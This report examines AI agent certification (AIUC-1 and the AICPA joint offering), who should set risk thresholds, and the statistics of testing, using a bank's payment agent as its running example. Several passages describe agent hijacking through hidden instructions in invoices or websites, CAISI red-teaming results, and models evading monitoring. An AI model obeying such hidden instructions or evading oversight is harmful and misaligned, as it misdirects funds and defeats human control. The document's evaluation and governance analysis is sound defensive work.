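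Mount Sinai checks its AI-assisted clinical tools by having a language model judge their output, requiring people to sign off, and measuring error rates. Nadkarni said the hospital still can't know when the first error will come. He thought that outside audits of every use would be unworkable, but that such audits become almost standard for high-risk decisions. Abbott also wanted oversight to increase with the risk to the individual or the system. On that view, the bank should pay for an outside assessment of its payment agent, but probably not of a program that suggests wording for staff emails.

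### Context and failures in operation

Buyers can tell an evaluator what would count as a failure. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Chowdhury says she helps clients define "good" every time she works with them. One client in the car industry worried that an AI navigation assistant would distract drivers. No existing benchmark covered this, so the evaluators had to devise a test. Chowdhury adds that the same product may need quite different tests if the company sells it to children instead of adults.

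For the payment agent, the bank can say which languages its customers speak, how large their payments usually are, and when nobody is on duty to stop a transfer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which owns the AIUC-1 certification scheme, suggested similar measures in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The measures in AIUC's *Response to Consultation* include the largest transaction an agent can make, how fast it can make transactions, and how long staff need to detect and reverse a mistake. The vendor may know the first two, but only the bank knows how long its staff need.

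Deployers also see failures that are too rare to appear in a test. Suppose the agent sends one payment in 50,000 to the wrong account. An assessor who tried 1,000 payments would have a 98% chance of seeing no such error. A bank that used the agent to pay five million invoices a year would have about 100 misdirected payments, and its complaints department would hear about many of them.

Near misses are useful too. If a clerk stops a $9,000 transfer to a forged account, no customer loses money and nobody outside the bank learns that the agent approved it. AIUC wants financial institutions to classify such events the same way and record what failed, how long detection took, which configuration was running and which control prevented the loss. With records from several banks, an evaluator could check whether clerks were catching the same forgery at each one and add it to the next test.

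Many companies don't keep records this good. Fortune (2026) reports that when its contributors asked operators how they measured AI's impact, roughly 70% said they didn't. The question was about benefits, but companies that don't measure those may not record an agent's near misses either.

### Purchasing power

A voluntary certificate is worth a vendor's money only if someone asks for it. Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, calls buyers' requests the clearest reason for a vendor to pursue certification. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, writes that enterprise buyers increasingly consider AI governance when they evaluate vendors. Sigman works for Schellman, which sells AIUC-1 audits, so he has an interest in making this claim.

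Buyers can also influence how good the certificate is. If the bank asks only whether the vendor is certified, the vendor has a strong incentive to choose the quickest assessor and the narrowest scope. The bank can counter this by asking which forged invoices the assessor tried and how many the agent paid, since a vendor with a superficial certificate may then lose the sale.

The bank needs enough detail to decide how to use the agent. Suppose a report shows that the agent rejected 996 of 1,000 forged invoices, and that the four it paid all named suppliers the customer had used before. The bank could then have its staff check any change to a known supplier's account number, which it wouldn't know to do from a badge alone. AIUC points out that boards, supervisors and technical staff need different amounts of detail, and recommends drawing all their reports from the same evidence.

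### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC launched AIUC-1 in 2025. It groups more than 50 controls, the safeguards a vendor must have in place, into six domains. The examples in the right-hand column apply these controls to the bank.

| Domain | What it covers | A question about the bank's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Data policies, access, leaks and unauthorised training | Can one customer find out whom another has paid? |
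| Security | Attacks, including hidden commands and tricks that get a model to break its rules | Does the agent obey white text on an invoice? |
| Safety | Harmful outputs and human review of them | How does it answer a distressed customer who can't pay? |
| Reliability | False statements and unauthorised use of tools | Does it ever report a payment that it didn't make? |
| Accountability | Approvals, plans for failures and checks on suppliers | Who at the vendor can raise the payment limit? |
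| Society | Cyberattacks, misuse and threats to national security | Could someone use it to attack another company? |

Some controls are compulsory, including all seven on data and privacy, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Others are optional, which can matter a great deal to a buyer. In an example AIUC gives the Financial Stability Board, an agent might issue an unauthorised refund. The controls restrict the agent's tools, limit its transactions and log its actions, but the vendor chooses whether to add human approval of sensitive actions. In the invoice-fraud example, having customers approve first payments to new accounts cut expected losses by 90%. Two payment agents with the same certificate could therefore lose very different amounts of money.

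Large buyers helped write the rules. KPMG (2026), an accounting and advisory firm, describes the AIUC-1 Consortium as more than 250 security leaders from Fortune 1000 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue. An earlier Schellman announcement put the number at more than 60. These people know what worries a big company's security department, and many have probably dealt with stolen data. A small shop that loses a week's takings to a faulty agent has no such representative. The consortium also includes members that aren't just buyers, since KPMG announced that it was joining at the same time as it announced its own certificate.

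The assessment Sigman describes typically takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the vendor's policies and safeguards, help the vendor fill them, and then test the agent with simulated attacks. An auditor from an accredited firm examines the evidence, and AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate. Quarterly retests between annual audits should catch some changes that would make a yearly certificate misleading.

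The number of tests is hard to interpret on its own. KPMG's certificate covers one product, aIQ Capture, which went through more than 900 tests. AiNews's account of ElevenLabs, a voice-agent company, reports more than 5,000 simulations for certification. If an agent passed 900 similar tests without a failure, the tester could be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than about one in 300 such cases. But if the tester spread the 900 tests evenly over nine kinds of attack, the 95% bound for any one kind would be only about one in 33. The bank therefore needs to know how many of the tests involved forged invoices.

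Certification also gives vendors access to insurance. ElevenLabs introduced a policy that covers what its voice agents do, which it qualified for through AIUC-1 certification. AIUC's founder, Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that vendors that pass could get better terms, much as drivers pay less to insure cars with airbags. He thinks this would improve vendors' behaviour faster than AI companies' voluntary commitments or regulation, which is hard to get right. The bank would still have to read the policy, because one that pays the vendor's legal costs may not return a customer's $3,000.

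### The joint offering with the AICPA

In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and AIUC announced a joint certification. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The certification is in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027, according to the AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy.

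The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes how the new assurance combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's existing framework for accountants' reports on a company's controls over its information systems. A SOC 2 report might show a bank whether a former employee of a vendor could still log in and change the settings of the vendor's AI agent, but not whether the agent obeys a command hidden in an invoice, which is the sort of thing AIUC tests. A bank that already asks suppliers for SOC 2 reports could get both kinds of evidence through a process its purchasing staff know.

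The AICPA has argued for some time that accountants should have a role in certifying AI. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* argues that they have the credibility and skills to evaluate AI systems. The AICPA represents people who would be paid for this work, but accountants have long given opinions that strangers rely on. They would still need technical evaluators to test the agent.

The AICPA is accepting comments until mid-January on proposed updates to the SOC 2 criteria. If the updates are adopted, buyers will need to check which edition an assessor used.

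### Criticisms of AIUC-1

Zeltser objects first to how much the vendor decides. The vendor chooses the agent, tools, data flows and setting that the assessment covers. The bank's vendor could submit a version that pays only existing payees, then sell the bank one that can pay anyone, possibly under the same product name.

The auditors that vendors choose from also compete for repeat business, and Zeltser says that promises of "fast and easy" reports have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2. Adding SOC 2 to AIUC-1 therefore doesn't remove the incentive to please the client, although it does bring in rules that AIUC doesn't control.

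His most serious objection is that AIUC fills several roles, from writing the rules to selling the insurance. He compares this with credit rating agencies, which rated the companies that paid them. That arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Another concern is that AIUC, as Sigman describes the process, helps vendors fix their gaps and then tests the result, so a tester who suggested a safeguard may be slow to notice that it doesn't work.

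AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest. It told the Financial Stability Board that certificates should "inform, and never substitute for" an institution's own judgment, and that relying on a few assurance providers could create false confidence across many institutions. That warning would apply to AIUC if most banks came to rely on its tests.

### Would insured losses keep the tester honest?

AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would itself bear losses on the agents it certifies. A rating agency, by contrast, could give a bond a generous rating without having to pay investors if the bond defaulted. A tester that insures what it certifies should be more careful because it has "skin in the game", a phrase used in *AIUC-1*, a Zeno.FM podcast with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani.

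How well this works depends on who pays the claims. If passing a weak agent earned AIUC $100,000 in fees and insurance income but added a 2% chance of a $10 million claim, the expected cost of the claim would be $200,000. AIUC would lose $100,000 on average if it paid the whole claim, but if it paid a tenth and other insurers paid the rest, its expected cost would be $20,000 and it would gain $80,000. The podcast links AIUC-1's insurance to Lloyd's of London, a market in which many insurers share risks, so a buyer relying on this argument should ask how much AIUC itself would lose. The other insurers would also have reason to want strict tests, but they would have to notice that the tests were weak.

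The incentive should be strongest for errors such as misdirected payments. Customers notice them within days, the amount lost is clear, and a claim soon reaches the insurer. If AIUC had passed several agents that pay forged invoices, it would find out in time to change the test.

The financial incentive to certify carefully is much weaker if the vendor never buys a policy, since AIUC then collects a fee for the certificate and pays nothing when the agent fails. The incentive is also weak for harm that the policy excludes, that takes years to appear or that nobody can trace to the agent. The insurer also pays nothing for damage above the policy's limit, so under a $10 million policy, a mistake that causes $500 million of harm would cost it no more than one that causes $10 million.

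These gaps matter most for the safety and society domains, where the victims may have no connection to the vendor or the bank. Zeltser warns that vendors can satisfy some controls there with documents alone. Sigman describes third-party testing as part of the safety domain, so the evidence may vary by control. When a control requires only documents and no insurer would pay for the harm, neither testing nor insurance gives AIUC much reason to be strict.

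### What users cannot supply

A buyer notices harm to itself first. Chowdhury mentions an AI agent that decides whether someone's challenge to an insurance decision is valid. The insurer would see the cost in its accounts if the agent accepted too many bad challenges, but if it rejected good ones, some policyholders would give up and the insurer might record a saving. A bank will quickly investigate an agent that loses the bank's money, but it may take longer to notice one that helps a criminal move money stolen from another bank's customers. The AICPA and AIUC describe their joint offering as a review of business risk, which is what buyers will pay for, and harms to policyholders or another bank's customers could fall partly outside it.

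Deployers often keep their records of failures private as well. A bank that publishes a list of the forged invoices its agent paid may frighten customers, help fraudsters and give lawyers evidence against it. AIUC accepts that any system for sharing incidents would need to protect confidentiality, personal data, legal privilege and security. But if no bank shares its failures, each has to discover the same forgery for itself, and evaluators studying how often payment agents fail will have only the figures that someone was willing to release.

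Testing has a related problem. Suppose ten banks use the same agent, a thorough test costs $200,000, and the result would save each bank $50,000. No bank would buy the test alone, although together they would save $500,000. If all ten split the cost, each would pay $20,000 and be $30,000 better off. But a bank that let the other nine pay and then read the result would keep the whole $50,000, so each bank has a reason to wait for the others.

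A certificate partly solves this, since the vendor can pay for one assessment and recover the cost through the price it charges all its customers. But the assessor then works for the vendor. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that authorities and industry should work towards pooled audits. These would let buyers share the cost themselves, though the buyers would still need some way to stop banks that hadn't paid from using the findings.

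Buyers may also struggle to judge the assessors. Shea Brown, founder of the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Large companies tend to turn to one of a few well-known assessors. Brown has a stake in this, since he sells assurance and wants accreditation for the field, but a bank that lacked the expertise to test an agent would plausibly find it hard to recognise a good tester.

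### What a buyer should check on a certificate

Zeltser's advice to buyers and AIUC's own list of what an assurance record should contain overlap a good deal. Before relying on a certificate, the bank should check:

- **Version:** which model, instructions and release of the agent the assessor examined, and whether the vendor is selling the same ones.
- **Tools:** what the agent could do during the tests, including the largest payment it could make and whether it could pay new accounts.
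- **Data flows:** what the agent could read, such as emails, invoices and records left by other agents, and where it could send information.
- **Exclusions:** which functions, optional controls and kinds of harm the assessment left out, and which problems the vendor hasn't fixed.
- **Date of the last test:** when AIUC or another tester last attacked the agent, and what happened. Zeltser recommends asking for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

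The bank can make a certificate out of date even if the vendor changes nothing. AIUC's examples of changes that call for reassessment include new transaction limits, different customers and new connections to other systems. If the assessor tested the agent with a $1,000 limit and the bank raises it to $10,000, the bank needs to have the affected controls retested.

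## Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Whether to accept a payment agent that pays three of every 1,000 forged invoices is a value judgement, because it depends on how much weight to give different people's losses and gains.

Suppose the vendor offers two versions of the agent. Each year, 1,000 customers would lose $300 each with the first version, and ten customers would lose $30,000 each with the second. The total is $300,000 either way, so a bank that cares only about the total would have no reason to prefer either. But many people would think it worse to wipe out ten families' savings. More testing could make the figures more precise, but it couldn't settle which outcome is worse.

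Facts can still change the answer. For example, if the bank refunds every victim the next day, customers will hardly care which version it chose. Facts can also rule out a version that loses more money, costs more and annoys customers more than its rival. The hard choices help some people but leave others worse off. Asking customers to approve every first payment to a new account, for instance, saves a few of them from large losses but interrupts many whom no fraudster would have targeted.

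### Types of threshold

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm, so it comes closest to being a direct judgement about how much risk is acceptable. It is also the hardest to check, because nobody can observe a probability directly.

A capability threshold is easier to test, but someone has to show that the capability would lead to harm. According to Jackson and colleagues, the AI company Magic considers a model's capability critical if it makes finding unknown software flaws at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker. This threshold is unusually specific, but it doesn't establish how many more attacks would follow or how much damage they would do.

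A training-compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, so a regulator can use it to decide which models to examine. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. A US executive order that is no longer in force used 10²⁶, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have crossed only the EU's limit. Compute is a poor guide to danger, because better data or methods can give a model trained with less compute the same abilities. The bank's agent could send money to thieves even if its model fell below both limits.

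*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability thresholds from red lines, which are capabilities that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Its examples come from a 2024 statement by Western and Chinese scientists, who wanted to rule out AI that can replicate or upgrade itself without people's express agreement and participation.

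| Threshold | What it measures | Example | Who could set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | At most ten misdirected payments per million | A public authority, or the bank if no rule exists |
| Capability | What a model can do, usually paired with safeguards | A model that finds unknown software flaws unaided needs restricted access | A regulator or developer, using safety researchers' threat models |
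| Red line | Capabilities that no safeguard would make acceptable | Copying itself without human approval | Governments, preferably by international agreement |
| Training compute | Operations used in training | 10²⁵ operations in the EU | Legislators or a regulator, with technical advice |

A regulator could use compute to choose which models to test, capabilities to decide when a developer must add safeguards, and a risk threshold to justify both decisions. A regulator that limits only compute and capabilities never has to state how much harm it will tolerate.

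### The OECD and Oxford survey

Schuett's team came from the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation), the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI (a research group). They invited 379 experts, 268 from the OECD's AI network and 111 AI researchers from outside it. In September and October 2024, 166 of the experts (44%) took part and rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though every question was optional.

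| Statement | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds | 1.54 |
| Governments should be able to enforce thresholds | 1.46 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies should both set thresholds | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
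| AI companies alone should set them now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts didn't want any single party to decide, but they objected to companies much more strongly than to governments. They also worried that companies might play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44).

Their support for panels is harder to interpret because almost every respondent belonged to a group that would get a seat. The panels would include governments, AI companies, academics, civil society and affected people. The result also doesn't show how a panel should decide when its members disagree.

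Private-sector participants differed from the others mainly on what should trigger outside scrutiny and how far to trust current tests:

| Statement | Private sector | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Use training compute to identify systems that need further scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 |
| Set separate thresholds for open models, which anyone can download | −0.42 | 0.52 |
| Base capability thresholds on risk thresholds | −0.08 | 0.70 |
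| Tell an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| The limits of today's evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set | 0.67 | 1.46 |

This pattern would fit a desire among companies to avoid outside scrutiny, but they may also know more about the drawbacks of compute limits. The private-sector group was small, probably about 25 people (about 22% of those who gave their sector), and could have included buyers and auditors as well as developers. Among 98 statements, a few such gaps could also arise by chance.

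The survey has other limits. It didn't ask whether thresholds are a good way to govern AI, which some participants doubted, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it may have implied that they are. People also use terms such as "risk threshold" in different ways, so participants may have understood them differently despite being given definitions. Nearly a third of respondents lived in the United States, and another 30% in Britain or France.

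The answers also date from autumn 2024, before the 2026 laws in California and Illinois and the White House accord. Experts may have changed their minds since then about what companies or governments can manage. A new survey would show whom experts prefer now, but not whether panels set better limits than governments do.

### The case for each decision-maker

AI companies already set the thresholds in their own safety frameworks, and they can revise a limit within days of discovering a new ability. But a company earns the revenue from a release while other people bear much of the harm. Defenders of letting companies decide can reply that companies should only choose limits stricter than a legal maximum. The survey included an arrangement like this, in which governments set the outer bounds and companies choose their own thresholds within them. This resolves the conflict of interest only if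 the legal maximum would protect people adequately by itself.

Governments can bind every company that sells in their territory, and voters can replace an elected government. *AI risk thresholds*, a policy paper from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argued before the February 2025 Paris summit that countries should agree on international thresholds because AI's harms cross borders. It pointed out that nuclear power, food and aviation already have internationally defined limits.

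A limit on harm can outlast the technology, so governments can set one even though they are slow and know less about AI than the companies do. A rule that a payment system may misdirect at most ten payments per million doesn't need rewriting when the vendor changes the model, although the tests might. CFG also recommended starting with imperfect limits and revising them, instead of waiting for certainty. These arguments for government limits are stronger for payment agents than for frontier models, where a government may loosen a limit to help its own country's companies compete.

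Panels of experts can often agree on a cautious limit before good data exist, as CFG says they have done in radiology and food safety. But knowing how likely a harm is doesn't give anyone the right to accept it on someone else's behalf. Whoever appoints the panel can also influence the recommended limit, since security specialists and economists might draw different limits from the same estimate. The panel could instead publish several possible limits, with the likely consequences of each and any dissenting views, and let a public body choose.

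The people who would suffer the harm have an obvious claim to a say. Some of the survey's participants warned that these people often lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. But a bank's customers don't need to understand language models to say whether they would accept a one-in-10,000 chance each year of losing $3,000 in return for no longer having to enter invoices by hand. The people a frontier model might harm are much harder to consult, because they could include nearly everyone.

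Officials sometimes estimate what risk people would accept from the risks they already take, such as driving. The experts were neutral about setting AI thresholds this way (−0.02). They mildly supported using expert opinion (0.63), limits borrowed from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). Drivers choose to drive and benefit from it directly, so driving is a doubtful comparison for the bank's customers, who may have had no say in whether the bank uses AI.

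### Who advises and who decides

A group can have essential knowledge without being the right one to decide. The experts rated AI companies at 1.12 as a source of input but at −1.43 as the only ones setting thresholds. They rated academic and research institutions highest for input (1.43), followed by civil society (1.28) and intergovernmental organisations (1.19). They rated the people most affected at 1.04 and the general public at 0.66.

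For the bank's agent, the vendor's engineers could estimate the lowest error rate they can achieve and what it would cost. Payments staff could calculate the losses at each rate, evaluation specialists could say how precisely anyone can measure the rate, and customers could say which losses would be hardest to bear. A banking regulator could then set the maximum rate, publish its reasons and answer for the decision in court or before legislators. The bank could still choose a stricter limit.

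If nobody is clearly responsible for the decision, each adviser may assume that someone else has made it. Whatever error rate the vendor achieves could then become the acceptable rate by default.

### The dispute over measuring progress by text prediction

In November and December 2026, senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about how to define a common limit for frontier models. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

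Models learn to predict text in the first stage of training, called pretraining. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of *p*, its loss for that word is −ln *p*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. If the probability rises to 1/2, perplexity falls to 2, so a lower number means better prediction. (In practice, the units are often parts of words.)

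Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, endorsed the proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that could loosen as safety methods improve.

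Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, which in principle takes the value judgement away from the companies. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke it. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Even if society sets the limit, a company that supplies both the measure and the data can still influence the outcome a great deal.

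Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss does not measure progress from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards models for tasks such as solving problems and writing code.

凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports Kaplan's examples of models whose loss was a poor guide to their capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while letting the more capable o3 through. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), OpenAI's graph also shows little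 difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

Kaplan also argued that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model could still be very capable, but its perplexity on text containing Z would be infinite, because −ln *p* grows without limit as *p*, the probability the model assigns to the letter, approaches zero. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one, such as a change in how the model divides text into pieces.

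Kaplan also worried that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Pachocki had already listed progress outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing laboratories among the proposal's problems. Kaplan's examples are therefore a good reason to add other measures, but not to ignore loss. Kaplan suggested also tracking models' abilities once all their training is complete, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) likewise argues that AI's share of AI development and people's ability to monitor AI deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

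Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would help if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They warn that developers could keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then catch up quickly once it was loosened.

The two companies are well qualified to debate what is measured by loss. But each might prefer a measure on which its rival reaches the limit first, so outsiders need the data that both have begun to publish. Even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't settle how much risk to accept. A score of 149 doesn't measure how likely a model is to cause a disaster, or determine how much likelihood people should tolerate.

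### Combining estimates of cyber risk

Jackson and colleagues want risk thresholds to be quantitative, so that people can tell when a model is approaching one. The survey's experts were less sure. Their mean response was 0.62, and 32% neither agreed nor disagreed. Jackson and colleagues illustrate their approach with phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. AI can make these messages more convincing, tailor them to each victim and send more of them, but it can also help defenders block them. Jackson and colleagues recommend a Bayesian network, which would link the probabilities of such events.

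This example uses invented figures to show how a regulator could compare experts' estimates with a risk threshold. Suppose phishing costs a bank's customers $10 million a year. Three experts put the chance that criminals will adopt a new AI model within a year at 20%, 40% and 60%, which averages 40%. If criminals adopt it, the experts expect annual losses of $25 million if the bank's filters fail to keep up and $13 million if they keep up, and they consider these equally likely. The chance of losing $25 million is then 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. If the regulator allows at most a 25% chance of annual losses above $20 million, the model passes.

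Investigators then find criminals selling phishing kits built on the model. The experts think there was a 60% chance of finding such kits if criminals were adopting the model, and a 10% chance if they weren't. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of adoption:

(0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 80%

The chance of losing $25 million doubles to 40%, so the model now exceeds the threshold without the regulator having to change how much risk it accepts.

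This calculation involves several judgements, including the choice to average the experts' estimates. The most worried expert put the chance of losing $25 million at 30% from the start, so on that estimate the model would have failed before anyone found the kits. The most optimistic expert put it at only 10%. A regulator that feared fraud more than delay might use the highest estimate instead of the average. It could also give more weight to experts whose past forecasts were accurate. If all three had relied on the same report, though, even close agreement between them would be weak evidence.

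The regulator also can't use the network to decide why the limit should be $20 million instead of $10 million, or whether to count losses at other banks. Jackson and colleagues don't propose a single definitive threshold. The survey's experts wanted separate thresholds for different kinds of harm, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22). Analysts could combine these by putting a price on each death, but that would add another value judgement.

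Someone also has to decide what happens when a model exceeds the limit. The experts strongly agreed that the developer should examine the model further before releasing it (1.49). Their average rating for an automatic ban on release was 0.00, mainly because they considered current methods of estimating risk unreliable. A regulator could respond to that uncertainty by giving the developer time to produce better evidence, which could leave the public exposed to the risk in the meantime, or by blocking the model until the developer produces it, which would make the developer bear the delay.

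Estimates of cyber risk can also go out of date quickly. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month. By November, Anthropic had found a state-sponsored espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. An estimate made that spring of how many skilled people an espionage campaign needed could have been badly wrong by winter. Whoever sets a risk threshold should therefore also say how often experts must revise the estimates behind it.

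## What happens when one party sets the threshold and another designs the test?

Suppose a banking regulator sets a limit of one unauthorised payment a year, on average, for a bank's payment agent targeted by fraudsters. The vendor hires a testing firm, which sends the agent 2,995 forged invoices. The agent pays none of them, so the firm reports with 95% confidence that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. The regulator and the firm have both done careful work, but if the bank faces 100,000 hostile attempts a year, an agent that passed this test could still make about 100 unauthorised payments.

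### How many trials a limit requires

Call the failure rate *d*. An agent that fails at that rate has a 1 − *d* chance of getting through one trial without a mistake. Its chance of getting through *n* independent trials is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. The tester wants enough trials that such an agent would have at most a 5% chance of a clean result:

(1 − *d*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *d*) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − *d*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

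*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *d*)

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, this is −2.9957 ÷ −0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 trials. For small limits, the number of trials is close to 3 ÷ *d*, so a limit 100 times stricter needs about 100 times as many. The regulator's limit of one payment in 100,000 attempts needs 299,572 trials.

| Average unauthorised payments a year | Failure rate | Clean trials needed | Chance that an agent at this rate passes a test of 2,995 trials |
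|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5% |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 74% |
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 97% |

An agent ten times worse than the regulator's limit would therefore pass the firm's test about three times out of four. At 50 cents a trial, the firm's test costs about $1,500 and the one the regulator needs costs about $150,000, so a vendor with a choice will probably pick the cheaper test.

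*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same formula to tests in which people or programs play the attacker. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would show no failures 59% of the time on AdvBench, a widely used collection of 520 harmful requests. It would show none 12% of the time on the largest of the eight collections Kaur reviewed, which has 2,100 items. However, seven of the eight are large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, so they are useful for detecting common failures.

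A test that allows no failures can also reject good products. An agent ten times safer than the regulator's limit would still fail the 299,572-trial test about a quarter of the time. If the rule allowed one mistake, the tester would need about 474,000 trials for the same confidence, but the vendor might gladly pay for the extra trials because the safer agent's chance of passing would rise from 74% to 92%.

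### When the trials don't represent real attacks

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that they represent the attacks the bank will face. Testers often write a few templates and vary the details, which makes the trials less independent. If the firm made its 2,995 invoices from about 120 templates with 25 versions each, an agent that spotted one version of a template would probably spot the others. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.1, the divisor would be 3.4, and the 2,995 invoices would be equivalent to about 880 independent ones. A clean result would then rule out only failure rates above roughly 1 in 300, or about 340 payments a year.

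Even millions of trials may reveal little if they don't resemble real attacks. For example, an agent could reject every forgery in English but pay most of those in Portuguese, and a tester who used only English would miss the problem.

Attackers also adapt. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measures how much this matters for agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in a document or website take over an agent. The tested agents ran on a Claude model from October 2024, and the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and its British counterpart then developed attacks specifically for that model on some of the tasks and tested them on others, where the best one worked 81% of the time. In a separate test of five kinds of attack, the average success rate rose from 57% with one try to 80%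 with 25.

The model is old, but newer ones have the same problem. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model, and some attacks that worked on one model also worked on others.

The tester's average of 1 failure in 1,000 was accurate for a random mix of forgeries, but the bank's failure rate will be higher if a fraudster finds the one forgery that works and sends copies of it. If 500 copies arrive before anyone notices, the agent may pay all 500.

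Skilled attackers can make testing more efficient too. Suppose a team's attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe agents but only 10% of acceptable ones. The campaign is then nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable agent as against an unsafe one. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts might need about 4,400 items to provide as much evidence as one failed campaign. But to estimate the 90%, the team first has to try its methods on an agent known to be unsafe, and the 10% is even harder to estimate. The whole campaign also counts as one trial, however many messages the team sends, because each attempt builds on the last.

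Forecasting offers another way to reduce the number of trials. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each query was to produce a bad response and found that the highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries. The paper used this pattern to forecast failures across up to 1,000 times as many queries as had been tested. In principle, tests on a few hundred invoices could help predict what happens with 300,000. But the forecast is reliable only if the test invoices resemble those the system will later receive, so it doesn't account for a fraudster who invents a new trick.

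### "Bounding the Black Box"

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certification procedure that deliberately separates the two jobs. A public authority first fixes an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of conditions, ε, in which the system must meet it. The developer then runs a statistical test, and the system passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than δ. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which society accepts even though some drivers who obey it will crash.

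The test needs only the system's outputs. For a network that recognises images, the developer takes pictures it classifies correctly, makes many small random changes to each, and records how confident the network is in the wrong answer it rates most likely. If these scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the developer can calculate how often a change would cause an error, even if none did in the test. The developer then averages the results over many pictures and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for sampling error.

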